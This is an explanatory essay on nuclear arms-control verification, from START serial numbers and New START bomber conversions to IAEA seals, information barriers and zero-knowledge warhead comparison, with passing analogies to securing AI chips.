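Analysts can count silos from photographs taken months apart because silos don't move, but a missile on a lorry may appear in two places or not at all. START I therefore imposed rules on the equipment and buildings around mobile missiles as well as on the missiles themselves. The owner could not build more shelters at a base than it needed for the launchers declared there. Training launchers had to be incapable of launching a missile and distinguishable from real ones by national technical means, which extended the SALT II approach from aircraft to lorries. According to *START* (1991), a summary dated two days before the treaty's signing, either side could ask the other up to seven times a year to display mobile launchers and bombers in the open at bases chosen by the requesting side.

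These measures made launchers easier to count but did not distinguish one missile from another, so START I required a serial number, or "unique identifier", on every mobile intercontinental missile. American monitors at the gates of the Votkinsk assembly plant counted new missiles as they came out. The parties entered the serial numbers in a shared database, and the owner had to report a missile's moves between bases and other permitted sites. The U.S. Department of State's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol* allowed inspectors to read the number from the missile's launch canister. They could then compare it with the database entry for the site they were inspecting.

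New START dropped the permanent monitoring at factories but extended unique identification numbers to all the intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers it covered. For example, the database might list four spare missiles in the maintenance building of a Russian base. American inspectors arrive at short notice and find four, but one has a number that the database places at a repair works 1,000 kilometres away. A count alone would not have revealed a problem. The inspectors can tell from the number that Russia has either failed to report a move or put the same number on two missiles, and the Americans can take that discrepancy to the treaty's joint commission. A number missing from the database would suggest an undeclared missile.

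However, inspectors had to take much on trust. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the owner applied the number "using its own technology", decided its size, and chose the place from which inspectors could read it. For a missile kept in a canister, the number appeared on both the first stage and the outside of the canister. An inspector reading the outer copy would have to assume that it matched the missile inside. Anyone who can read a painted number can also copy it. Designers of AI chips try to avoid this weakness by putting a secret key inside the chip.

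Critics of New START also objected that the United States could not be certain every missile's number was unique, because Russia supplied the list and nobody independently counted new missiles as they left the factory. An inspector at one base cannot know whether a second missile with the same number is hidden in a forest. American negotiators replied that the risk was smaller than in the 1980s. The Soviet Union had then built dozens of missiles a year, while Russia was adding six or seven, and fifteen years of inspections under START I had given the United States a much firmer starting count. This was a fair answer in the treaty's first years, but it became less reassuring with time because it depended on Russian production staying low and inspections continuing.

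### How many warheads are under the nose cone

Serial numbers identify a missile but don't show how many warheads it carries, and two missiles of the same type can look identical while carrying different numbers. START I largely avoided this problem by counting every missile of a type as carrying the same number of warheads. Inspectors could look under the nose cones of a few missiles each year, but only to confirm that none carried more than that number. The owner could cover the whole front end as long as inspectors could still confirm this. A missile counted as carrying eight warheads might therefore carry five without the inspectors learning it.

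New START required the actual number of re-entry vehicles on each missile, so the covers had to change. The owner could still hide the vehicles' shape and construction, but had to cover each one separately so that inspectors could count them. Inspectors learned only the number, much as they would learn only one fact from the narrow device on the vault door. They also had to stand in front of the missile, on the owner's territory and with the owner's permission.

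Each side could make ten such visits a year and choose one missile on each. Suppose an owner has 200 deployed missiles and has secretly added warheads to 20 of them. If the inspectors pick ten different missiles at random, they have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the owner has cheated on only two missiles, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. These visits are therefore much better at discouraging large violations than at finding small ones. Large violations matter more to the military balance, but a government that regards any breach as a sign of bad faith may not be satisfied with inspections that are likely to miss small ones.

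### The end of New START

The system worked as intended for several years. In the treaty's first eleven months, the United States conducted 16 inspections in Russia and Russia conducted 17 in the United States, and the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. Both completed the required reductions by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), and in 2021 they extended the treaty for five years.

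By then the inspections had already stopped. Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that they ceased in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying it could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat. The Kremlin promised to keep to the numerical limits, but Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) notes that it also halted the required data exchanges. The missiles may still have had their serial numbers, but American inspectors could no longer read them, and the United States had no up-to-date list to compare them with.

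New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side. This left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), President Donald Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused to be included. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both sides saw a need to begin talks as soon as possible, and it doubted that an informal extension was possible.

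No successor treaty had followed by early December 2026. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

Satellites still pass over the silos and airfields, because both states use them for ordinary intelligence whether or not a treaty is in force. New START barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or concealing weapons in ways that impeded verification. Those obligations and the right to count covered re-entry vehicles at a missile base lapsed with the treaty.

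## Restrictions on weapons that other states could not check

The altered tankers and numbered missiles of the SALT and START treaties were useful because the other side could see them. Both superpowers also restricted some of their weapons in ways that a rival could not check. A few of these restrictions caused years-long disputes, even where they probably worked as their owners claimed.

### Coded locks on American nuclear weapons

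A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Without the right code, the circuits that prepare the weapon for arming do not work, so a thief or a disobedient crew cannot readily set it off. Higher American authorities, not the crew, hold the code and release it with an order to use the weapon. A weapons designer quoted by the computer scientist Bellovin (2004) described bypassing the lock as very difficult.

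The locks addressed a problem inside NATO. By the early 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its allies' forces in Europe, including on allied fighter-bombers. A congressional committee worried that the United States had legally "lost possession" of those weapons, according to a summary of declassified documents in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020). American guards stood near the aircraft, but allied pilots would fly them. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President John F. Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The engineers later gave the lock a less restrictive-sounding name to appease the military.

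Bellovin writes that the locks guard against enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops, but that the allies were the original motivation. The United States could be confident in the locks because it built them, tested them and controlled the codes.

A Soviet general in 1965 could not have confirmed that every American bomb in West Germany had a coded lock. He might have welcomed such locks, since they made an unauthorised attack less likely. But the Americans had good reason not to let him examine a bomb, because anyone who learns how a lock works is closer to defeating it. Even a perfect demonstration would not have addressed his main fear, which was that the American president would decide to attack. The locks stopped people who lacked the code, but the president could release them at any time.

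### The range of the Backfire bomber

The Soviet Union maintained that range and design limited its Tupolev-22M, which NATO called Backfire, to the role of a medium bomber, so it should not count towards the SALT II ceiling. American officials at first argued that it could take off from forward bases, fly high at subsonic speed, strike the continental United States without refuelling, and land in a third country.

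Neither side could tell by looking at the Backfire whether it was a strategic bomber, because a bomber's range depends on the weight of its bombs, its altitude and its speed, as well as on its fuel tanks. *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, put the usual threshold for a strategic bomber at an unrefuelled range of about 6,000 kilometres. It reported recent estimates of the Backfire's range from 3,500 to 6,000 miles (roughly 5,600 to 9,700 kilometres), which ran from below that threshold to well above it.

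In-flight refuelling made the bomber's unrefuelled range less important. Published photographs showed a refuelling probe above the Backfire's nose, and the Soviet Union already had tankers. The Heritage Foundation argued that enough new tankers would make disputes about the bomber's range irrelevant. The US Joint Chiefs recommended counting the Backfire. But the United States also had aircraft of disputed status, including fighter-bombers in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, and did not want them counted. Many observers thought the United States was willing to exempt the Backfire in exchange for the exclusion of these aircraft.

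The two governments settled the matter outside the treaty's text. In June 1979 Leonid Brezhnev handed Jimmy Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the Backfire the ability to operate at intercontinental distances, including by refuelling in flight. Brezhnev also confirmed that production would not exceed 30 aircraft a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential.

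American intelligence could check some of this better than the rest. Satellite photographs of airfields could give a rough count of new aircraft, so a production rate of 60 a year would probably have become apparent. The Soviet Union later removed the refuelling probes, and photographs could show that they were missing. But a ground crew could refit a probe, so its absence showed little about what the bomber could do after some preparation. The same treaty required the Bison tankers to have observable differences that would take visible work to undo.

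The question returned with a modernised version, the Tu-22M3M. New START counted a bomber as heavy if its unrefuelled range exceeded 8,000 kilometres or if it was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and some Americans suspected that the new version would pass the range threshold. Russia told American lawmakers in a December 2018 letter that it had no plans to add in-flight refuelling or new longer-range weapons, according to TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019). Brezhnev had given a similar assurance 39 years earlier. Vaddi and Acton (2020), in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, pointed out that a long-range ballistic missile carried under the aircraft could give it strategic reach without any change to its fuel tanks. They proposed banning such missiles from bombers that a treaty did not count.

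### The launchers in Romania and Poland

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not ban missiles of the same range on ships. American warships carry the Mk-41, a vertical launcher that can hold many kinds of missile, including the Tomahawk cruise missile. The United States used a version of this launcher on land at Aegis Ashore, a missile-defence site at Deveselu in Romania that opened in May 2016. A second site followed in Poland.

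Russia called the deployment a flagrant violation. According to the Azerbaijani news agency APA, the Russian Foreign Ministry argued that the launchers were similar to the Mk-41, which could fire Tomahawks. The ministry later demanded that the United States destroy the launchers in Romania. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that the demand appeared to be a response to an American accusation, first made in 2014, that Russia was developing a banned missile of its own.

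The United States answered that the sites could fire only interceptors, which the treaty permitted. The State Department conceded that the launcher shared structural components with the naval one, but said that the system "lacks the software, fire control hardware, support equipment, and other infrastructure" for cruise missiles. The statement, reproduced in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty*, also cited agreements with Romania and Poland that defined the sites as defensive. *A Decade of U.S.-Romanian Missile Defense Cooperation* (Dodge, 2021) adds that any new capability would most likely have required the United States to renegotiate its agreement with Romania. That agreement gave Romania some control over the site, but Russia was not a party to it and had little reason to rely on a NATO member to enforce it.

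The United States had the stronger legal case. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*, a launcher of this kind broke the treaty only if it had launched a banned missile from the ground, and none had. But Russia had only an American promise to rely on for the facts, and The Nation's *Is Russia Solely to Blame for Violations of the INF Treaty?* argued that the modifications needed to launch such a missile would be relatively simple.

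In August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk missile from a Mk-41 launcher on land, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The launcher appeared to have been bolted to a lorry trailer. The Federation of American Scientists did not regard the short interval as evidence of earlier cheating, because the test combined an existing missile with an existing launcher. Because the launcher was an existing one, the test also showed that the launcher itself did not prevent a Tomahawk from being fired on land. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) explains that the US Army has since put a variant of the Mk-41 into Typhon, a land-based system designed to fire Tomahawks. These facts do not prove that the launchers in Romania could have fired one, but they do mean that the difference between those launchers and ones that could lay in the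 software and supporting equipment, which Russia had not inspected.

Proving to a rival what software can do is particularly difficult. An inspector can see whether a launch cell is empty, but a computer's circuit boards look much the same whatever program is running. The inspector would have to study the program itself, and a missile-defence system's code could reveal how to defeat its interceptors. Even if the United States had accepted that risk, the inspector's findings would have held only until someone changed the program. The Romanian site stood down for a scheduled update in the summer of 2019. Dodge states that the update added no capabilities, but an outsider had no way to confirm this.

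Both governments eventually proposed inspections. In October 2020 Vladimir Putin offered to let the United States check that Russia's Kaliningrad exclave held no 9M729 cruise missiles, the main subject of the American accusations, if Russia could inspect the Aegis Ashore launchers. In January 2022 the United States responded with an offer to discuss ways of confirming that there were no Tomahawks at the two Aegis Ashore sites, if Russia opened two missile bases of Washington's choosing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* (2022).

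The American offer avoided the software problem, because inspectors can find a missile more easily than a line of code. But inspections would have confirmed only that there were no Tomahawks at the sites, whereas Russia's complaint was that the launchers could fire them. The United States could have brought in missiles after an inspection, so inspectors would have had to keep returning. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the United States withdrew from the talks. Inspections might not have settled the dispute anyway. The Federation of American Scientists suspected that Putin's main objection was to missile defences in Europe.

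### The conversions under New START

New START limited each side to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including those not deployed. It counted bombers by their equipment, whatever their mission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, the American total early in the treaty included about 144 bombers, and fewer than half of them had nuclear missions. The rest were "phantom" bombers, which counted because they still had some nuclear equipment. A government could remove a launcher or bomber from its total by making it incapable of using nuclear weapons.

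The United States did this with 56 launch tubes, four on each of its 14 submarines that carry Trident missiles, and with 41 B-52H bombers. In February 2018, the deadline for both sides to meet the limits, Russia announced that it could not confirm the results. It also objected that the United States did not count four silos that crews used for training. By 2021 the Russian Foreign Ministry was adding the three groups together and saying that the United States exceeded its limit by 101, as The New Daily (2021) reported.

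A burst of gas pushes a Trident missile out of its tube before its engine ignites. The US Navy removed the gas generators from the 56 tubes and bolted steel covers over the top. Russia argued that workers could easily take the covers off. It also complained that the covers, which blocked missiles from the tubes, prevented inspectors from seeing whether a tube could still hold one. According to Vaddi and Acton, the United States had removed components to disable the launchers but would not let Russian inspectors verify the removal.

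The US Air Force removed the switch and connection box that the bombers' crews needed to enable nuclear weapons, fitted a plate where the switch had been, and capped the loose wires. It left the attachment points for nuclear weapons in place because conventional weapons use them too. Russian inspectors saw the first converted aircraft by the end of 2015. Russia still maintained that it could not confirm that the other 40 had received the same changes, or that the Air Force would not quickly reinstall the parts.

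The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. While the treaty was in force, Russia could send inspectors to check that the tubes and bombers remained disabled. The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the Russian claims false and said the United States had declared its procedures, demonstrated them and exhibited the results as the treaty required.

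The treaty's wording gave some support to both governments. Its protocol required a side to carry out a conversion so that the other "can confirm the results", and to demonstrate the procedure if it was ambiguous. The analyst Pavel Podvig noted in *New START controversies* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2018) that the demonstration did not have to convince anyone. He first concluded that Russia probably had a point, but became less sure after finding that the protocol listed the removal of critical components as an acceptable method. The negotiators had apparently wanted conversion to be cheap, partly because Russia had complained about the cost of START's procedures. The Congressional Research Service describes the New START rules as far less demanding than the earlier ones. The cheaper rules were also less clear about what a convincing conversion would look like.

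Vaddi and Acton believed that the United States had acted in good faith but would probably have raised the same objections if Russia had converted its tubes this way. To address the complaint, American officials offered a written cabinet-level declaration that the United States did not intend to restore the bombers, and a closer look at the steel covers. Russia called the offers a step in the right direction but asked for more. The declaration would have been another promise about future conduct, but the closer look would at least have provided evidence. By 2023 the two sides had agreed on extra voluntary measures for the submarines, according to the U.S. State Department, but Russian inspectors had to visit to benefit from them, and inspections had stopped in 2020.

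When Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, its Foreign Ministry accused the United States of a "material breach". The dispute was probably not the main reason for the suspension. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) identifies Putin's chief grievance as the claim that the United States and NATO openly sought Russia's strategic defeat. The suspension then left Washington with a similar problem. The U.S. State Department complained in its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) that without Russian notifications the United States had lost a principal means of learning about Russia's conversions.

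### How easily the bombers could change back

Later events have supported the Russian claim that the B-52 conversions were reversible. In December 2024 President Joe Biden signed a law that allowed the Air Force to restore the bombers' nuclear equipment once New START had ended. The Air Force estimated the cost at $4.5 million, or $150,000 for each of the 30 converted aircraft still in active service (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). In June 2024, before Albon reported this estimate, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, had said that restoration would cost a great deal of money. An official in the B-52 programme described the work as "relatively easy", according to Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*. They also quote a former B-52 pilot, Mark Gunzinger, who called the partial conversion a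 hedge against future uncertainty.

After the treaty expired in February 2026, the Air Force's Global Strike Command said it could make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable if the president ordered it, which would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52s from 46 to 76. Each can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the larger fleet could in theory carry 1,520. But Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate of only about 500 such missiles for the B-52 force, so the extra aircraft would not immediately add as much striking power as their capacity suggests.

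The treaty permitted reversible conversions, so none of this shows that the United States broke it. But an accurate statement about the bombers' present condition did not satisfy Moscow, because a rival has to plan for what the other side could do next year as well as for what it has today.

Outsiders can at least tell nuclear-capable B-52s from the others. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* notes that the nuclear-capable aircraft have a pair of prominent antennas on the rear fuselage. These help an observer count the aircraft that the Air Force has equipped for nuclear missions, but the lack of antennas does not physically prevent a crew from carrying a nuclear missile.

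### Conversions that Russia accepted

The United States had earlier converted four other Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, and Russia accepted the result. The Navy had reduced the length and diameter of their tubes, so an inspector could look down a tube and see that a Trident missile would not fit, without learning anything about electronics or trusting a list of missing parts. Vaddi and Acton proposed making this the standard for future conversions, with inspectors entitled to view the inside of the tube from above.

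Restoring a narrowed tube also takes much longer than removing a bolted cover. This matters because a rival needs time to notice the work and respond. Suppose inspectors visit every 60 days and the rival needs 90 days to prepare its forces. If the owner starts restoring its weapons just after a visit, the rival may not be ready until day 150. A conversion that takes a year to undo leaves ample time, while one that takes a month gives the owner a four-month lead. If the owner can undo a restriction by loading new software in an afternoon, no practical schedule of visits will give enough warning. An off-switch in a chip's software would have the same weakness if the owner could change it.

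The B-1B bomber was a less clear-cut case than the narrowed tubes. The US Air Force welded metal sleeves into the attachment points for cruise-missile pylons, so the pylons would no longer fit, and removed the cable connectors that carried the arming signal to nuclear weapons in the bomb bays. Inspectors could see both changes, but a determined owner could reverse them. In 2026 the Vietnamese news site Soha, citing unnamed media sources and analysts, reported that the Pentagon was considering restoring the aircraft's nuclear role.

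The physical changes to the B-1B were only part of the reason Russia accepted it as non-nuclear. The Air Force had converted the entire fleet, so inspectors did not have to distinguish nuclear B-1Bs from conventional ones. According to Vaddi and Acton, Russia also accepted the aircraft partly because they were based separately from the bombers that the treaty counted. To use a B-1B in a nuclear attack, the United States would have had to restore the aircraft and bring it together with nuclear weapons, giving Russia more activity to detect. Russia asked the United States to base the converted B-52s separately too, at bases with no facilities for nuclear weapons, but the United States refused because the treaty did not require it.

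## Instruments that both owner and inspector must trust

Inspectors could check a narrowed submarine tube by looking into it, but they cannot check a nuclear warhead that way, because its design is secret and they would normally see only a closed container. Past treaties avoided this problem by counting missiles and bombers instead. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves, including those in storage, would need an instrument that could distinguish a real warhead from a dummy without revealing the weapon's design.

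Both sides would have to trust that instrument. The owner must be sure that it reveals no more than the agreed result, and the verifier must be sure that the result is true. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) calls the owner's check "certification" and the verifier's check "authentication". Either side is fairly easy to satisfy alone. A sealed box with no display would satisfy any owner, and a laboratory instrument that displayed every reading would satisfy most verifiers. The demands conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private. An owner left alone with it could add a switch that turns on the green light, and a verifier left alone with it could add a memory chip that keeps the readings.

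The owner wants total confidence, while the inspector usually has to settle for "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues think bargaining offsets this imbalance, because either side can veto a design and because today's owner will be the inspector on the return visit. The second reason applies only if the inspecting state also has warheads.

### Seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has an easier task because much of what it measures is not secret. IAEA's *Small device big effect* describes one of the agency's main instruments, a coin-sized copper and brass seal that has no electronics and has been in use since the 1960s. The inspector loops a wire around the item and closes its ends inside the seal, which has unique markings on its inner surfaces. On a later visit, sometimes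 years afterwards, an inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal to headquarters for checking. In 2021, the agency verified more than 17,000 seals that need no power.

An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened that closure since the inspector left. It does not show what was in the container beforehand or reveal a hole in the back, so the inspector examines the container too. DSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, reports the IAEA's concern that somebody could bypass a seal and then repair or counterfeit it. According to the IAEA, a newer design has patterns etched into aluminium and polycarbonate, and inspectors can check it on the spot. Critics writing in Disarmament Diplomacy objected that the agency had taken over seals developed for American domestic security with little or no modification. This matters because a domestic seal mainly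 has to expose a thief, while a treaty seal may spend years in the hands of a state with its own laboratories.

Seals don't help while a container is legitimately open. Refuelling a reactor can take weeks, so the IAEA leaves cameras recording. In *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (2016), Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi dated the current type of camera to 2010 and expected the agency to need a successor from 2025. Electronics close to the image sensor sign each picture by computing a number from the picture and a secret key. If somebody later alters or replaces the picture, the number no longer matches. A tamper-indicating case surrounds the electronics, because anyone who extracted the key could sign forgeries.

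The signature shows which camera took the picture and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the camera had a clear view. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues point out in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* that if somebody puts a photograph of the room in front of the lens, the camera will produce validly signed pictures of the photograph. The agency can reduce the risk by placing cameras in view of each other. Baldwin and colleagues also built a test rig that shines spots of coloured light into the scene. If the inspectors vary the spots unpredictably, an earlier recording won't show the current pattern.

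Inspectors can also fool themselves by trusting a reading because it matches their expectations. Sandia National Laboratories (2015) warned that "These are the numbers I was expecting" is no basis for accepting a result from an unattended instrument.

### A warhead behind a red or green light

Suppose the owner presents a closed container and declares that it holds a warhead of a certain type. The material inside gives off gamma rays, and a detector can count how many arrive at each energy. The resulting spectrum depends on the isotopes, their mass and their arrangement, so it is good evidence of what the container holds. But the owner cannot let the inspectors see the spectrum, because it would reveal those details of the warhead. An information barrier encloses the detector's electronics, analyses the spectrum automatically and shows only a pass or a fail.

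The two sides can program the barrier to test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. But Glaser, Barak and Goldston note in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the parties have set the thresholds, the owner knows exactly which substitutions will pass. The alternative is to compare the item with a template, a recording made from a reference warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) observes that every comparison depends on the template being authentic. If the reference is a dummy, identical dummies will match it. Inspectors might therefore choose the reference themselves from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies.

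A simple statistic can make the comparison. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, divide the spectrum into twelve energy bands and calculate

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² ÷ *T*,

where *T* is the template's count in a band and *M* is the count from the inspected item. Take only three bands, with template counts of 400, 900 and 100. A genuine warhead might give 420, 870 and 110, and each band then contributes 1, for a total of 3. A substitute that gave 300, 900 and 200 would score 25 + 0 + 100 = 125. If the agreed limit were 20, the light would be green for the genuine warhead and red for the substitute.

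For a few minutes, however, the secret spectrum is inside the machine. The owner may fear that a hidden component stores it, or that small differences in how long the light takes to come on reveal something about it. The inspectors may fear that the light is unconnected to the measurement. Glaser said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can build a machine that gives a green light on demand. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) notes more generally that barriers shift the problem of verification from the warhead to software and electronics. Earlier prototypes had a good deal of both. One American system used five computers, and a successor ran on Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that after thirty years of research nobody had demonstrated a barrier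 that an owner would allow near classified items and an inspector would trust.

### The British and Norwegian exercises

In 2007 Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier, the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges Britain not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, so Britain had a legal duty, as well as a military reason, to protect its weapon designs.

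Norway and the United Kingdom swapped roles for exercises in Norway in 2008 and 2009. Norwegians played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from "Luvania". A cobalt-60 source stood in for the bomb's core. According to their paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), each country built one information barrier to a joint design. The electronics lit a green lamp if they detected the declared material and a red one if they did not, then deleted the data. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the owner to swap modules and could examine the ones removed. Afterwards they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which was also the best place to hide a means of faking the result.

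Both barriers worked in the 2009 exercise. But the owner supplied all the equipment in the secure area, its staff took the measurements, and the inspectors did not authenticate any of the equipment during the exercise. The success is therefore better evidence about the procedures than about whether a suspicious inspector could have trusted the lamp.

In a December 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site. The owner again supplied and operated the equipment, although it agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to slides from the UK Government (2012). It withheld the building plans and would not discuss how it made the containers. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors therefore could not rule out that the owner could "spoof" the radiation measurement, and did not develop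 a suitable inspection strategy. Even a perfect barrier would not have solved this, because the equipment might have accurately measured a radioactive source hidden in the wall instead of the item under inspection.

The partners later adapted the barrier to check whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeded a threshold, and in 2012 they tested it on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland. They wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. In 2015 they still described the barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. Participants in a walkthrough exercise by the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of more than 25 states, were more hopeful. They concluded that barriers and other potential technologies should make multilateral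 monitoring of dismantlement possible. However, they were judging the whole procedure and assumed that somebody would supply a barrier both sides could trust.

### Processors too old to suspect

Kütt and Glaser tried to meet that need with the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers, including the Apple IIe they used for their prototype. A manufacturer of that period had no reason to plant a flaw that would defeat a warhead inspection system nobody had yet designed. The chip has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, which leaves little room for a hidden function. Enthusiasts have photographed its circuits and built a working replica transistor by transistor. The inspection program is about 4,000 bytes long, short enough for both sides to read in full.

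The researchers connected the computer to a standard gamma-ray detector through two circuit cards of their own design. They used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item and the same source with a little caesium-137 added as the fake. The χ² scores from 150 measurements of each fell into two clearly separate groups. One measurement would take two or three minutes at the count rates they expect in a real inspection. The test showed that the old machine is powerful enough for the job, but it used no warhead or plutonium.

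The argument from age covers only the old parts, and the circuit cards and the program were new. A company also still makes the 6502, so an owner could put a modern chip in an old-looking case. Kütt and Glaser planned to use X-ray microscopy to compare chips with the known design, or to confirm the age of the parts directly.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier that has no processor and is built from about 500 separate resistors, transistors and similar parts, each about a centimetre across. A generator sends pulses of neutrons through the object, and slower neutrons reach the detector later. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so a shortage at a particular arrival time points to a particular isotope. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows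 and displays the total on a row of lights. It distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, which represented the genuine weapon, from plates of depleted uranium.

Raw signals from the detector pass through only 15 of the parts, so the owner knows where a leak could occur. Even two totals might reveal something about a weapon, so the owner also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still tamper with a part in the factory or in transit. They also have not worked out how the parties would authenticate the detector, the cables or the power supply.

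### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier records the secret data and then hides it from the inspector. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed never recording the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographers introduced in the 1980s as a way to convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

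Neutrons pass through the item and strike an array of detectors behind it, in which they form bubbles that people can count. Dense parts of the item let fewer neutrons through, so the pattern of counts would normally be a picture of the design. To prevent this, the owner secretly exposes the detectors beforehand to the negative of that picture. Suppose that a detector with nothing in front of it would collect 1,000 bubbles, and that a fake warhead lets through too few neutrons at one position:

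| Detector | Bubbles already loaded | Added by a genuine item | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 600 | 900 |
| C | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

The inspectors see only the totals. For a genuine item every total is 1,000, which they knew in advance, so they learn nothing about the design. Real counts vary by chance, typically by about √1,000, or 32. The 900 at detector B is 100 too low, about three times the usual variation. The size of the variation is the same however the 1,000 is divided between loading and exposure, so it reveals nothing about the design either.

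An owner could try to cheat by loading 400 bubbles into detector B, which would bring the fake's total back to 1,000. To prevent this, the owner must supply two loaded arrays, and the inspectors decide at random which to use for the reference warhead and which for the item under test. If only one array suits the fake, the inspectors have an even chance of pairing it with the reference instead. Detector B would then show 1,100 behind the reference and 900 behind the fake. The owner's chance of escaping detection in five rounds is one in 32, in line with the 95 per cent confidence that Glaser and Goldston (2015) give for five rounds. A wrong pairing would also show the inspectors how the fake differs from the real weapon, so the method protects the owner's secrets only if the owner is honest.

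The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) described a small physical version. Two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood represented the warhead, with seven bubble detectors behind them. The team loaded the detectors with the negative of one arrangement, then tested that arrangement and four altered ones ten times each, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. The matching arrangement gave a flat result apart from random variation. The test clearly detected three of the altered arrangements: one with the pattern reversed, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The evidence was weaker for the fourth, which had one steel cube replaced with aluminium, because a genuine item would give a result that far from flat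 about 1.3 per cent of the time. The team recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

Because the detectors have no electronics, they cannot contain a hidden program. The inspectors still need to know that the detectors are ordinary, so the protocol lets them take some home to test. The owner has to watch the inspectors, because the experiment's design assumes that they only count bubbles and measure nothing else, such as the radioactivity that neutrons leave in the detectors.

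### Checking the instrument itself

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way for both sides to check an instrument when neither can be allowed to examine it last. The two sides design the instrument together and build several copies, all of which the owner certifies. The inspectors then pick one copy at random for the inspection and others to take home and dismantle. The copy used to measure a warhead never leaves the site, so the owner's secrets stay there too.

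Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors use one and take three home. If the owner has rigged two of the ten, the inspectors have a 2/10 chance of using a rigged copy and then a 2/3 chance of taking home only clean ones. The owner therefore succeeds about 13 per cent of the time, and rigging any other number would make success less likely. The inspectors could reduce the owner's chances by taking more copies home, although MacArthur and colleagues warn that guarding all the copies can become cumbersome and expensive.

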